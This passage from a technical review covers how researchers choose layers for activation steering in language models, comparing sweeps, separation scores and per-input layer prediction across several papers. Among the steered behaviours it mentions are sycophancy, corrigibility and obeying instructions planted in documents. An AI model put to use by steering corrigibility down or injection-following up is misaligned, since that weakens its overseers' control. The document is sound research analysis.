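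Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, come closer to the quick test. They steered 14 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, towards and away from five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Their most successful vectors were mean-difference vectors built from 500 first-person statements expressing a trait and 500 expressing its opposite.

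At each layer, they raised the coefficient one step at a time, with each step equal to half the distance between the average activations of the two groups of statements at that layer. They stopped when average fluency fell below 95 per cent of its unsteered level, when more than 5 per cent of the answers fell below 90 per cent of that level, or when the answers repeated from one step to the next. This let them look for the best result at each layer, whereas the Llama 2 sweep had tried only one strength in each direction.

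Blas and colleagues ran two tests at every setting. In the free-text test, the model was given short situations and wrote what it would do in up to 64 tokens. The other test was a 120-item personality inventory with a forced choice from A to E. On the free-text test, steering generally worked best near the middle layers, across models and traits. The inventory showed no clear pattern. One small model, gemma-3-1b-it, produced only one valid result, so they left it out of the later analysis.

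Their grading may have affected which layers scored best. Using a frontier model at every step would have been expensive, so they trained small classifiers on the same statements that supplied the vectors. The classifiers were given the answers without the questions, so they could score a layer highly because the model sounded like the statements, even if its answer did not suit the situation. Blas and colleagues acknowledge the bias and used GPT-5.1 to grade the final comparisons between methods, but they had already used the classifiers to choose the layers.

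Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, compared layers in four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The six behaviours included refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions planted in a document. They scaled each vector to the average length of an activation, so a coefficient of 1 was a relative dose of roughly 1, and tried coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. They compared only two or three layers per model:

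| Model | Layers in the model | Layers compared | Layer chosen | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 15, 20, 25 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 20, 32 | 20 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 20, 21 | 20 | 0.83 |
| QwQ-32B | 64 | 32, 50 | 32 | 0.50 |

For all four models, Kortukov and colleagues chose the earliest layer they tried, so a still earlier layer might have been better. This matters most for gpt-oss-20b, where steering ruined almost every answer for three of the six behaviours. They count these as failures of activation steering, but they tried no layer before layer 20 of 24, and injecting so late may have caused the failures.

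Such a coarse comparison is understandable given how much GPU time a full sweep would take. On the DeepSeek model, a run for one behaviour at one coefficient took between 2 and 20 hours on a single GPU, because the model wrote ten long answers to each of 100 prompts. Sweeping all 32 layers with six non-zero coefficients would require 192 such runs, or 384 to 3,840 GPU-hours for one behaviour, which is too long for a quick test.

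Most of the layers chosen in these studies lie between a third and just over halfway through the model. That is a sensible range for a tester who can test only a few layers, but there are exceptions in both directions. The wedding vector peaked at a depth of 0.13, and in Raj's four-model trial the chosen depths were 0.35 to 0.52 in three models but 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5.

### Depth mixed with dose

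The Llama 2 sweep used a fixed coefficient, so the relative dose varied with the layer. Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for different behaviours the same length but kept the natural differences in length between layers. They tried a range of coefficients only after choosing the best layer, so they could not have picked a layer that needed a larger coefficient.

The invented numbers below show how much this can matter. The tester adds a vector of length 12 at each of four layers of an imaginary model in turn and records how many percentage points the behaviour rises. The tester then repeats the sweep with the vector rescaled to 30 per cent of the stream's length at each layer.

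| Layer (invented data) | Stream length | Relative dose of a vector of length 12 | Effect of that vector | Effect at a dose of 0.3 | Coherent answers at a dose of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0.60 | **24** | 12 | 98% |
| 12 | 40 | 0.30 | 21 | 21 | 96% |
| 18 | 80 | 0.15 | 15 | **30** | 82% |
| 24 | 160 | 0.075 | 3 | 12 | 70% |

Layer 6 seems best when the vector has the same length at every layer, but that gives layer 18 only a quarter of the dose that layer 6 gets. With equal doses, layer 18 is best by a clear margin. If the tester also requires 90 per cent of the answers to be coherent, layer 12 is best.

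The invented effects grow in proportion to the dose, and real effects often nearly do over a limited range. Blas and colleagues tested ten evenly spaced coefficients between zero and the best one, and in 89 per cent of cases a straight line explained at least 85 per cent of the variation. But they tested only the best layers, and only coefficients within the range that had kept the text fluent. Measuring the effect at the new dose is therefore safer than calculating it from the old one.

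Comparing layers at equal doses is not entirely fair either, because one layer may tolerate a stronger push than another. In the invented example, layer 18 might still beat layer 12 at a dose of 0.25, if the answers stayed coherent. It is better to try several coefficients at every layer and compare each layer's strongest result above the same quality threshold. Blas and colleagues did roughly this with their fluency limit.

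The choice of threshold also matters. Kortukov and colleagues' main comparison accepted coefficients that made fewer than 10 per cent of additional answers unusable, meaning they no longer followed the required format. Within this limit, steering still raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is, in 9 of 12 cases on the DeepSeek model. An answer can end with a valid letter after a page of poor reasoning, so a layer may pass a format check even if a reader would reject its output.

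Dose also depends on how many tokens receive the vector. Blas and colleagues found the strongest effects when they steered at every token of the answer, and the next strongest when they steered at every other token. Only the Llama 2 sweep steered at every token of the answer, so its peak at layer 13 and the GPT-2-XL peak at layer 6 come from different interventions as well as different models.

### The measure can move the peak

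The best layer for steering a model's choice of letter may differ from the best layer for steering its written answers. When Blas and colleagues raised conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, the best layer was 17 on the inventory and 14 in free text. Another vector, built from the model's "Yes" and "No" answers to whether a statement described it, worked best at layer 0, the first, on the inventory and at layer 27, the last, in free text. At layer 27 it needed a coefficient of 60 and raised the score by only 0.3 on a five-point scale. Reporting only the layer number would have hidden how small this effect was.

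A steering vector can also score well on a forced choice for the wrong reason. In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) steered GPT-2 Small towards reassuring users and measured the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". In the format they describe, the reassuring answer is always A. Their vector is the average activation after choosing A minus the average after choosing B, so it points towards the letter A as well as towards reassurance. The score could rise just because the model prefers the letter. A random vector and one at right angles to theirs had little effect, which rules out that any push would have worked but doesn't show whether the effect came from reassurance or the letter.

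Switching the letters in half of the questions would remove most of this problem, but it would not show that the same layer is best for free text. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to choose layer 13 of the 7B model, then used that layer for free text too. The vectors did change the written answers, so the layer worked well enough, but another might have changed them more. A developer who cares about written answers should run at least the final comparison between layers on written answers, even if that means trying fewer layers.

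Counting words is also a biased way to score completions. The wedding sweep gave full credit to any completion that contained a wedding word, even if the sentence made no sense. Rating the completions for relevance or style might have favoured a different layer.

### Picking the winner inflates its score

Suppose that steering works equally well at all 30 layers of a model and produces the behaviour half of the time. A tester asks 50 yes-or-no questions at each layer. Chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of

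$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 30 rates would exceed the true rate by about two standard deviations on average. The tester would report a "best" layer with a success rate of about 64 per cent, even though every layer's true rate was 50.

The inflation is usually smaller in practice because the tester asks the same questions at every layer, so a question that is unusually easy to steer raises every layer's score. If the errors at any two layers had a correlation of 0.75, the expected inflation would fall to about 7 points. Scoring the probability of each answer instead of counting yes or no also reduces the noise. But searching over several coefficients as well as layers makes it more likely that some setting will score well by luck.

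Inflation of this size could not have produced the larger Llama 2 effects. In the 13B model at layer 13, changing the coefficient from −1 to 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.45 to 0.83. For sycophancy, the same change raised the average probability of the sycophantic answer only from 0.56 to 0.60. The unsteered model scored 0.63, so neither direction of steering made it more sycophantic on these questions. Selection could easily create or hide a difference of a few hundredths.

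Repeating the test at the best-scoring layer with new questions removes the inflation. Checking the neighbouring layers is less reliable. A peak across several adjacent layers is less likely to be chance than a spike at one layer, but performance can change sharply between adjacent layers without being chance, as it did around layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### A causal effect is not a location

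A well-run sweep gives causal evidence because the researcher changes only the activation at one layer. If random vectors of the same length don't have the same effect, the direction of the vector must matter. Turner and colleagues rightly limit this conclusion to the contexts they examined. The result also applies only to the vector, range of doses and measure tested.

A peak in a layer sweep shows where adding a vector most influences the output. It doesn't show where the model itself computes the behaviour, which may be at other layers or spread over many. The layer 13 vector from Llama 2 worked at some earlier layers too, and the wedding vector worked from the first layer onwards, so a researcher can evidently insert a signal before the model would normally have produced it.

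Ismail and colleagues injected the reassurance vector at layer 0 and measured its effect at later layers by converting the activations there directly into logits. The preference for A responded sharply to the coefficient when read at layer 1, but only weakly at layer 11. They suggest that the model encodes reassurance early and then dilutes it. But the same pattern could appear if later layers cancelled an artificial change to the activations, or if the vector mainly encoded the answer letter. They acknowledge that their sweeps don't identify the components responsible, which would require experiments on individual attention heads and feed-forward steps.

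A layer where steering fails is just as hard to interpret, because the behaviour can still be readable there. In Llama 2, vectors from layers in the second half of the model resembled one another more than vectors from equally distant early layers did. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of the behaviour stabilises in that half. Yet the layer 13 vector lost most of its effect when added there.

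## Choosing the layer from activations without steering

A tester who steers at one layer can try every layer in turn. Steering at several layers at once may have a stronger effect, but then the number of combinations grows too fast. To choose $K$ layers out of $L$ by trial, the tester has to try

$$\binom{L}{K} = \frac{L!}{K!\,(L-K)!}$$

different sets. A model with 32 layers has 32 single layers, 496 pairs and 4,960 sets of three. With two coefficients and 50 questions per set, as in the Llama 2 sweep, the sets of three would need 496,000 short runs, compared with 3,200 for the single layers. If 3,200 runs take eight minutes, 496,000 take almost 21 hours, and that is for multiple-choice questions.

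Several research groups have tried to choose layers using the activations that the tester stored while building the vector. Computing a score from these activations takes little time and needs no new data. But the activations come from an unsteered model, and the tester wants to know how the later layers will respond when the vector is added.

### Scores based on separation

The simplest method is to train a probe at each layer and steer where the probe is most accurate on texts it wasn't trained on. If the probe labels 70 per cent of the texts correctly at layer 5 and 95 per cent at layer 15, the tester steers at layer 15. This method doesn't help the tester choose among a dozen layers where the probe is almost perfect. The probe may also rely on a different direction from the one the tester plans to add.

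Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, measure separation along the steering vector itself and combine it with a measure of how well the contrast pairs agree. The score for layer $\ell$ is

$$S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell, \qquad D_\ell = \frac{B_\ell}{B_\ell + W_\ell}$$

Here $B_\ell$ is the scatter between the averages of the two groups of texts, and $W_\ell$ is the scatter of individual texts around their own group's average, both measured along the vector. $C_\ell$ is the average cosine similarity between the vector and each pair's difference.

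The three pairs from the earlier worked example had differences (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, 0). Suppose the texts without the behaviour have 0, 2 and 1 as their first numbers, so the texts with it have 2, 3 and 4. The group averages are 1 and 3, each a distance of 1 from the overall average of 2. With six texts, $B = 6 \times 1^2 = 6$. The squared distances of the texts from their own group's average add up to $W = 4$, so $D = 6/10 = 0.6$. The cosine similarities are 0.89, 0.71 and 1, so $C$ is 0.87 and the score is 1.47. (The real calculation first standardises each number in the activations, which this example skips.)

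Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, compared LayerNavigator's choices with the best layer found by steering at every layer. They used Yes-or-No questions about persona traits such as conscientiousness. Across three models and three traits, LayerNavigator's top-ranked layer for mean-difference vectors was one or two layers from the best in eight of nine cases, and 23 layers away in the ninth. The models have between 28 and 48 layers, so a random guess would usually miss by much more than two layers.

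LayerNavigator did worse when Le and Le reworded the texts used to build the vectors. Their software swapped synonyms, altered characters or replaced whole words to find wordings that kept the meaning but made steering fail. The average error in LayerNavigator's choice of layer rose from 3.6 layers to 8.1. Ordinary variation in wording should do less damage than wordings chosen this way, but the result is a reason to recompute the score on a second set of pairs before relying on it.

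Separation alone can be enough to choose the layer. *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, reports that the discriminability index $d'$ reliably identified the best layer on five multiple-choice datasets in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Researchers had already used $d'$ to predict which behaviours respond to steering. In its standard definition, $d'$ is the distance between the two group averages divided by the spread within a group, so it ranks layers in the same order as $D$ when both use the same activations. The paper's result covers only one model and one question format.

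Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, propose a rule that gives a set of layers instead of a ranking. They compute the mean-difference vector at every layer and choose the one most similar, on average, to all the others as a shared direction $d$. A layer qualifies if the average activations of the two groups, $\mu_\ell^+$ and $\mu_\ell^-$, lie on opposite sides of zero along this direction:

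$$(\mu_\ell^+ \cdot d)\,(\mu_\ell^- \cdot d) < 0$$

A layer with averages of 2 and −2 qualifies, while one with averages of 6 and 2 doesn't, even though the groups are equally far apart. In Qwen2.5-7B, both averages were close to zero in the early layers, clearly opposite in the middle layers, and less strongly opposite in the late ones.

Dang and Ngo rotate activations without changing their length, so it matters which side of zero an activation starts on. It's less obvious why this should matter when adding a vector, which moves every activation by the same amount. In tests on eight models with up to 9 billion parameters, their method kept the text coherent and left general test scores almost unchanged, while earlier rotation methods often broke down on the smaller models. Leaving some layers unsteered therefore seems to help. But the main comparisons were with other steering methods, so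 they don't show that the rule for choosing layers finds the best ones.

### A score based on how much the pairs differ

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, start from the pair differences, since these are what a mean-difference vector averages. LayerNavigator's $D$ depends on the two groups of activations instead, and its $C$ depends only on the directions of the differences, so neither measures how widely the differences are scattered. TopoSteer measures this as follows:

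1. Run the model on every text and store the activation at the last token, for every layer.
2. Standardise each number in the activation, by subtracting its average over all the texts and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Subtract the two activations in each pair, which gives one point per pair.
4. Join the points with straight edges into a single tree, making the total length as small as possible.
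5. Use that total as the layer's score, and steer at the $K$ highest-scoring layers with ordinary mean-difference vectors.

The distances between the three points (1, 0), (1, 2) and (4, 2) are 2, 3 and about 3.6. The shortest tree connecting the points uses the edges of length 2 and 3, so the score is 5.

Moving all three points by the same amount would leave the score at 5, so their average doesn't directly affect the score. It has an indirect effect because the standard deviation in step 2 grows with the distance between the two groups. All else being equal, a layer that separates the groups better gets a lower score.

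This can reverse LayerNavigator's ranking. In the earlier example, $B$ was 6 and $W$ was 4. If every text were twice as far from its group's average, $W$ would be 16 and $D$ would fall from 0.6 to 6/22, or about 0.27. The tree would double in length if the standardisation were held fixed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that $D$ and the tree's length always move in opposite directions when the spread changes and the averages stay the same.

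The proof shows that the two scores can disagree, but not which one is better for choosing a layer. One argument against rewarding spread is that the more the pairs differ, the less well their average represents any of them. Nguyen and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which the pairs form two clusters. The long edge between the clusters raises the score, but the average points into the gap between them.

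They therefore also report the longest edge's share of the total. In the three-point example this is 3/5, or 0.6, which isn't a concern because the share can't be lower than 0.5 with three points. With 700 pairs and equal edges, the share would be 1/699, or 0.14 per cent, so a much larger share would mean that one edge stands out.

The format of the questions can also produce a large share. When the answers are Yes and No, each pair difference includes the difference between those two words, with a sign that depends on which answer shows the trait. In Llama-8B, the longest edge split the 700 pairs into the same two halves of 350 at every layer, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the Yes and No answers. This split does not harm the steering vector, because the Yes and No parts cancel in the average, but it is the kind of pattern the share is meant to detect.

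### How the scores did on five models

Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on six persona traits, using about 700 pairs per trait to build the vectors and 100 other questions to measure the effect. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the trait, with steering at one layer with a coefficient of 1. The random layers come from the middle third of the model, so they reflect the common advice to steer near the middle. The unit-length variant of TopoSteer rescales every pair difference to length 1 before building the tree, so only their directions affect the tree.

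| Model | Unsteered | Random | $D$ alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

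On Llama-8B, TopoSteer's layers raised the probability by 5.8 points, more than twice the 2.4 points from random layers. On Qwen-7B, all the methods were within about half a point of one another, so using a score to choose layers would have gained a tester almost nothing. Averaged over the five models, LayerNavigator beat the random choice by 1.1 points, and standard TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator by 0.4. The random choice was a single draw for each trait, so luck could account for some of the 1.1 points.

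The only large gain over LayerNavigator came from the unit-length variant on Qwen-3B. This variant scored layer 35, the last layer, highest for all six traits, so always steering at the last layer would have given the same result without computing any scores. LayerNavigator's top layers were between 21 and 25, and steering at its chosen layer for conscientiousness lowered the probability from 69.4 to 61.3 per cent.

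The variants differed even more with steering at three layers. On Qwen-3B, the unit-length variant reached 79.7 per cent, while the standard variant fell to 61.1 per cent, below the unsteered model and slightly below random choice. But the unit-length variant also made the text somewhat less fluent, with average perplexity rising from about 4.8 to 8.6.

Nguyen and colleagues count ten wins, one tie and four losses for TopoSteer against LayerNavigator across the five models and sets of one, two or three layers. This count matches the results of the unit-length variant. The standard variant has seven wins, one tie and seven losses.

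A tester has to pick a variant before seeing the results, so taking the better figure for each model would overstate what TopoSteer offers. The standard variant, the paper's main method, would have gained a tester little over LayerNavigator. On these results the unit-length variant looks like the better choice for a single layer, since it was never more than a point behind the standard one. But its advantage over LayerNavigator depends almost entirely on Qwen-3B. Without that model, the unit-length variant averages 81.1 per cent and LayerNavigator 81.0 per cent.

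In a broader search, Nguyen and colleagues tried many topological scores with several measures of distance and up to five layers, then picked the best combination for each model and trait after seeing the results. These combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases. However, picking the best of so many candidates inflates the results, and no single score was best throughout, so a tester couldn't have known in advance which to use.

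### Where a probe reads best and where steering works best

Choosing a layer by probe accuracy assumes that a behaviour is easiest to change where it is easiest to detect. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* tests this assumption with emotions in three models that handle text, images and sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers steered towards joy, anger and sadness at each of 28 layers and used a classifier to grade 16,800 written answers. The table gives the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across a model's layers.

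| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The researchers had decided beforehand that either a correlation below 0.30 or a distance of at least five layers between the peaks would count against the assumption. In all three models, the correlation was at least 0.30, but the peaks were at least five layers apart. Layers with more accurate probes therefore tended to be better for steering, but the layer with the most accurate probe was a poor choice.

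The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the best layer for steering, partly because accuracy can level off. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe had reached 95 per cent of its peak accuracy by layer 20, and accuracy rose only slightly from there to the peak at layer 27. Choosing the first layer to reach 95 per cent would have found the best layer for steering. That rule would not have worked on MiniCPM, where the probe was most accurate nine layers before the best steering layer.

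The researchers also trained these probes on activations from speech or images and tested them on text, so the accuracy measures how well a probe for an emotion carries over from one kind of input to another. A probe trained and tested on text, which a tester would normally use, might be most accurate at a different layer.

According to the paper, the peak in Qwen2.5-Omni comes late because the choice of words is largely fixed by then. When the researchers converted each layer's activations directly into token scores, the word for the emotion typically entered the top 50 at layer 23. Layer 27 is also the model's last layer.

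Yet the last layer was the best single choice for Qwen-3B in the persona tests. The difference may come from what the two studies measured. On Yes-or-No questions, a last-layer vector could raise the average score just by making one answer more likely, if the unsteered model was too inclined to give the other. Nguyen and colleagues did not grade written answers for the traits, so their results can't show whether this explains the difference.

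### One layer or several

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* reports that steering in the middle-to-late layers is about 26 times as effective as steering at the layer where the probe is most accurate, but this compares four layers with one. The table gives the rise in the probability of joy in Qwen2.5-Omni's answers to 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Rise in joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |
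| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |

Moving the vector from layer 27 to layer 18 made the effect about 7 times as large, and steering at three more layers made it another 3.6 times as large, which together give the factor of 26. The paper concludes that position matters more than the number of layers, which is true when the two changes are compared as ratios. In absolute terms, however, the move added 0.13 to the effect and the extra layers added 0.40, three-quarters of the total increase.

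The ratios are also unstable, because the effect at layer 27 could well be zero. If it had been 0.01 instead of 0.021, the gap would have been 55-fold. The interval for layer 18 also includes zero, although the full sweep found a similar effect there (0.194) using 100 answers. Position probably matters, but a tester who steers at one layer should not expect a 26-fold gain from moving the vector.

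At each of the four layers, the researchers added a vector 12 per cent as long as the activation, so using extra layers also increased the total dose. They report no run with a larger dose at layer 18 alone, so some of the gain may have come from the larger total dose.

They also tested 12 pairs of layers. For joy, eight pairs had a larger effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects, and the strongest pairs were between layers 14 and 22. For sadness, six pairs did worse than the best single layer. Using four layers at similar relative depths in the other two models raised joy by 0.415 in Phi-4 but only by 0.022 in MiniCPM, where the interval included zero. Copying a set of layers from one model to another is therefore risky.

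Steering at more layers can reverse a gain. With LayerNavigator's choices on Llama-3B, the average over the six traits was 73.8 per cent with one layer, 81.4 with two and 75.1 with three. For the self-improvement trait, adding a third layer lowered the probability from 82.0 to 64.2 per cent, below the unsteered model's 71.0. Nguyen and colleagues added the full vector at every layer, so the combined dose may have been too strong.

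LayerNavigator and the basic form of TopoSteer can't predict this, because they score each layer separately in the unsteered model. Their top-ranked layers are also often neighbours. For conscientiousness in Qwen-3B, LayerNavigator's top three were layers 21, 22 and 23, and steering at all three lowered the probability from 69.4 to 51.6 per cent.

A tester could steer at the top-scoring layer first, then recompute the vectors and scores in the steered model before choosing the next layer. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with three layers, and the extra passes through the data brought no improvement. Standard TopoSteer, which recomputes the scores, averaged 78.8 per cent over the five models, compared with 79.4 per cent when they computed the scores only once.

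### Using a score to shorten a sweep

The scores are more useful for deciding which layers to test first. If generating and grading free text takes about five minutes per setting, as it did for Robertson and colleagues, testing 32 single layers at one coefficient would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, while testing the six with the highest scores would take half an hour. Testing every set of three layers would take more than 17 days with all 32 layers (4,960 sets), but 1 hour and 40 minutes with those six (20 sets). The saving was smaller when Robertson and colleagues used a score to narrow the layers in their search.

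TopoSteer saves less time on multiple-choice questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a method that first steers at every layer on 200 labelled questions, then learns to choose layers separately for each input. For all six traits together, that method took an average of 15.9 minutes per model, and TopoSteer took 8.4. The slower method averaged 81.3 per cent and standard TopoSteer 78.9. The unit-length variant's results average 81.5 over the same settings, so whether the extra steering was worthwhile again depends on the variant.

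A shortlist should also include a few lower-ranked layers. On Qwen-3B, LayerNavigator's top six layers for some traits would all have come from the same part of the model, and searching only those layers would have missed the higher scores at the end. Including a middle layer and a late one adds only two trials.

If steering at the top-scoring layer changes the behaviour on new prompts and the text stays coherent, the vector works, even if another layer would have worked better. If the behaviour doesn't change, the top-scoring layer may be the wrong one, as it was on Qwen-3B, so the tester should try other layers before concluding that the behaviour is hard to steer.

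## Choosing a different layer for each input

A layer sweep picks the layer with the best average effect over many questions, but that layer may not be the best one for a given question. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) examine how much this matters, first in a model small enough to work through by hand and then in real chat models.

### A model with four tokens

The constructed model has a vocabulary of four tokens and two numbers per activation. Layer 1 looks up a fixed pair of numbers for the input token. Layer 2 replaces any negative number with zero, and a last step turns the result into logits. The behaviour score is a function of the logits. In terms of layer 2's output $(a, b)$, it simplifies to

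$$u = 2a - 1 + q(b)$$

where $q(b)$ is 0 at $b = 0$, falls in a straight line to −3 at $b = 4$, stays there until $b = 12$, and then rises in a straight line through 0 at $b = 16$ to 3 at $b = 20$.

Tokens 1 and 2 show the behaviour, and tokens 3 and 4 don't. The mean-difference vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

Token 1 starts as (1, −32). Layer 2 turns this into (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. Adding the vector at layer 1 gives (2, −38), which layer 2 turns into (2, 0), and the score rises to 3. Adding the vector at layer 2 gives (2, 4), and the score falls to 0. The effects are reversed for token 2, which starts as (1, 16). Steering at layer 1 gives (2, 10) and a score of 0, while steering at layer 2 gives (2, 20) and a score of 6.

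| Input | Layer 1 activation | Unsteered score | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, −32) | 1 | **3** | 0 |
| Token 2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | **6** |
| Token 3 | (0, −8) | −1 | **1** | −2 |
| Token 4 | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | **4** |
| Average | | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

A layer sweep would choose layer 2, which raises the average from 0 to 2 but pushes tokens 1 and 3 the wrong way. Using the better layer for each token would raise the average to 3.5.

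The example proves only that such cases can exist, and it depends on the bends in $q(b)$. If the score were linear in the logits, the same layer would be best for all four tokens. Gadgil and colleagues score real models by the difference between two logits, which is linear, so any variation in the best layer must come from the many nonlinear layers between the injection and the logits.

### The gain from choosing with hindsight

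Gadgil and colleagues tested steering on 13 datasets of 1,000 two-choice questions each, covering behaviours such as narcissism, corrigibility and belief in utilitarianism. They added mean-difference vectors at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. They computed steerability separately for each question, then compared each question's best layer with the layer that had the highest average steerability for that behaviour.

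Using the best layer for each question instead of a fixed layer raised steerability by an average of 55 per cent in Llama and 86 per cent in Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen, and it ranged from early to late across questions.

These gains are an upper bound. To reach them, a tester would have to steer every question at every layer, knowing which answer shows the behaviour, and keep the best layer for each question. Picking the best layer inflates its score, as in a layer sweep, but here it does so separately for every question. If a question's slopes averaged 1 and varied at random between layers with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of 32 independent slopes would average about 2, an apparent gain of 100 per cent. Slopes at real layers are less independent, but the upper bound alone doesn't show that anyone could predict the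 best layer from the prompt.

### Predicting the layer from the prompt

Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network for each behaviour. They labelled each of 400 training questions with its best layer. An OpenAI embedding model turned each prompt into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and the network learned to predict the best layer from those numbers. For a new prompt, they steered at the layer with the highest predicted probability.

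| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 55% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 86% |

The network achieved roughly a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. The share of questions that steering moved in the intended direction rose from 75 to 85 per cent in Llama, but only from 83 to 85 per cent in Qwen.

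Part of the shortfall probably comes from having too little training data. In Qwen, an average of 35 different layers were best for at least one training question, which leaves about 11 questions per layer. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because each question's second-best and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average. Gadgil and colleagues therefore simplified the labels by assigning each question whichever of its top three layers was most often the best across the dataset. The gains rose to 22 per cent in Llama and 17 per cent in Qwen.

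The predictions also helped on prompts that differed from those in training. Gadgil and colleagues added a sentence to the system message or the question, telling the model that it did or didn't have the trait. Across the four variants, the predicted layers beat the fixed layers by 14 to 47 per cent in Llama and by 12 to 29 per cent in Qwen. Gadgil and colleagues report no ceiling for these variants, so it is unknown how much of the possible gain the predictions recovered. The change to the prompts was mild, since the behaviour and the question format stayed the same.

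Adapting the vector to each input may matter more than adapting the layer. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, keep the layer fixed and train a small network to predict a different vector for each input. When Gadgil and colleagues tried this on their own questions, steerability rose to 2.098 in Llama and 1.888 in Qwen, a larger gain than they got from changing the layer. Adapting both the vector and the layer raised it to 2.363 and 2.071.

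Gadgil and colleagues say that their method needs no extra data collection, because choosing a fixed layer also requires a sweep. That is true only if the fixed-layer sweep is just as large. Labelling 400 questions at 32 layers and seven coefficients takes 89,600 runs, 28 times as many as the 3,200 in the original Llama 2 sweep. The method is too slow for a quick test, since Gadgil and colleagues report seven hours of data collection per behaviour for Llama and eleven for Qwen.

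### Several layers for each input

Steering at the two layers the network ranked highest, instead of only the first, raised steerability further, from 1.502 to 1.746 in Llama and from 1.675 to 2.094 in Qwen. Adding a third layer lowered it slightly in both models. Some of the gain from the second layer may come from applying more steering in total. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) combines a layer checked in advance for each trait with one chosen for the prompt at run time. Neither method determines how many layers a given prompt needs.

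Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, choose the number of layers as well. Their method works on Yes-or-No questions about persona traits:

1. Steer 200 training questions at each of 32 layers, one layer at a time, and record how much the probability of the answer that shows the trait rises.
2. Train a small network to rank the layers from an embedding of the prompt.
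3. Train a classifier to predict, from the same embedding, whether Yes or No shows the trait.
4. For a new prompt, steer at the top-ranked layer, then at the top two, and so on up to a maximum of five. Keep the number of layers that most favours the predicted answer.

Training needs the correct label for every question, but a new prompt needs none. A new question template would require retraining.

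They tested the method on six traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. Without steering, Llama already gave the trait answer a probability of at least 99 per cent on 42 per cent of the questions, and Aya did so on 80 per cent. The table leaves out these questions because they had little room for improvement. It gives the average rise in the probability of the trait answer, in percentage points, with steering at exactly three layers.

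| How the three layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, one set per trait | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed set on the training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, one for Yes and one for No | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Predicted separately for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best set for each prompt, with hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Averaged trait by trait, the predictions recovered 93 per cent of the hindsight gain in Llama and 66 per cent in Aya. *Where to Steer* used different models, measures and numbers of layers, so its results, which look far worse, are not directly comparable.

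With the two fixed sets, the classifier predicts whether Yes or No shows the trait in each prompt, and the tester uses the set of layers that worked best for that answer on the training questions. This did about as well as predicting the layers separately for each prompt in Llama, and clearly better in Aya. Most of the apparent need for different layers therefore came from the difference between questions where Yes shows the trait and questions where No does. In Llama, when a single fixed choice of layers lowered the trait answer on the No questions, it raised the trait answer by 10 to 19 points on the Yes questions.

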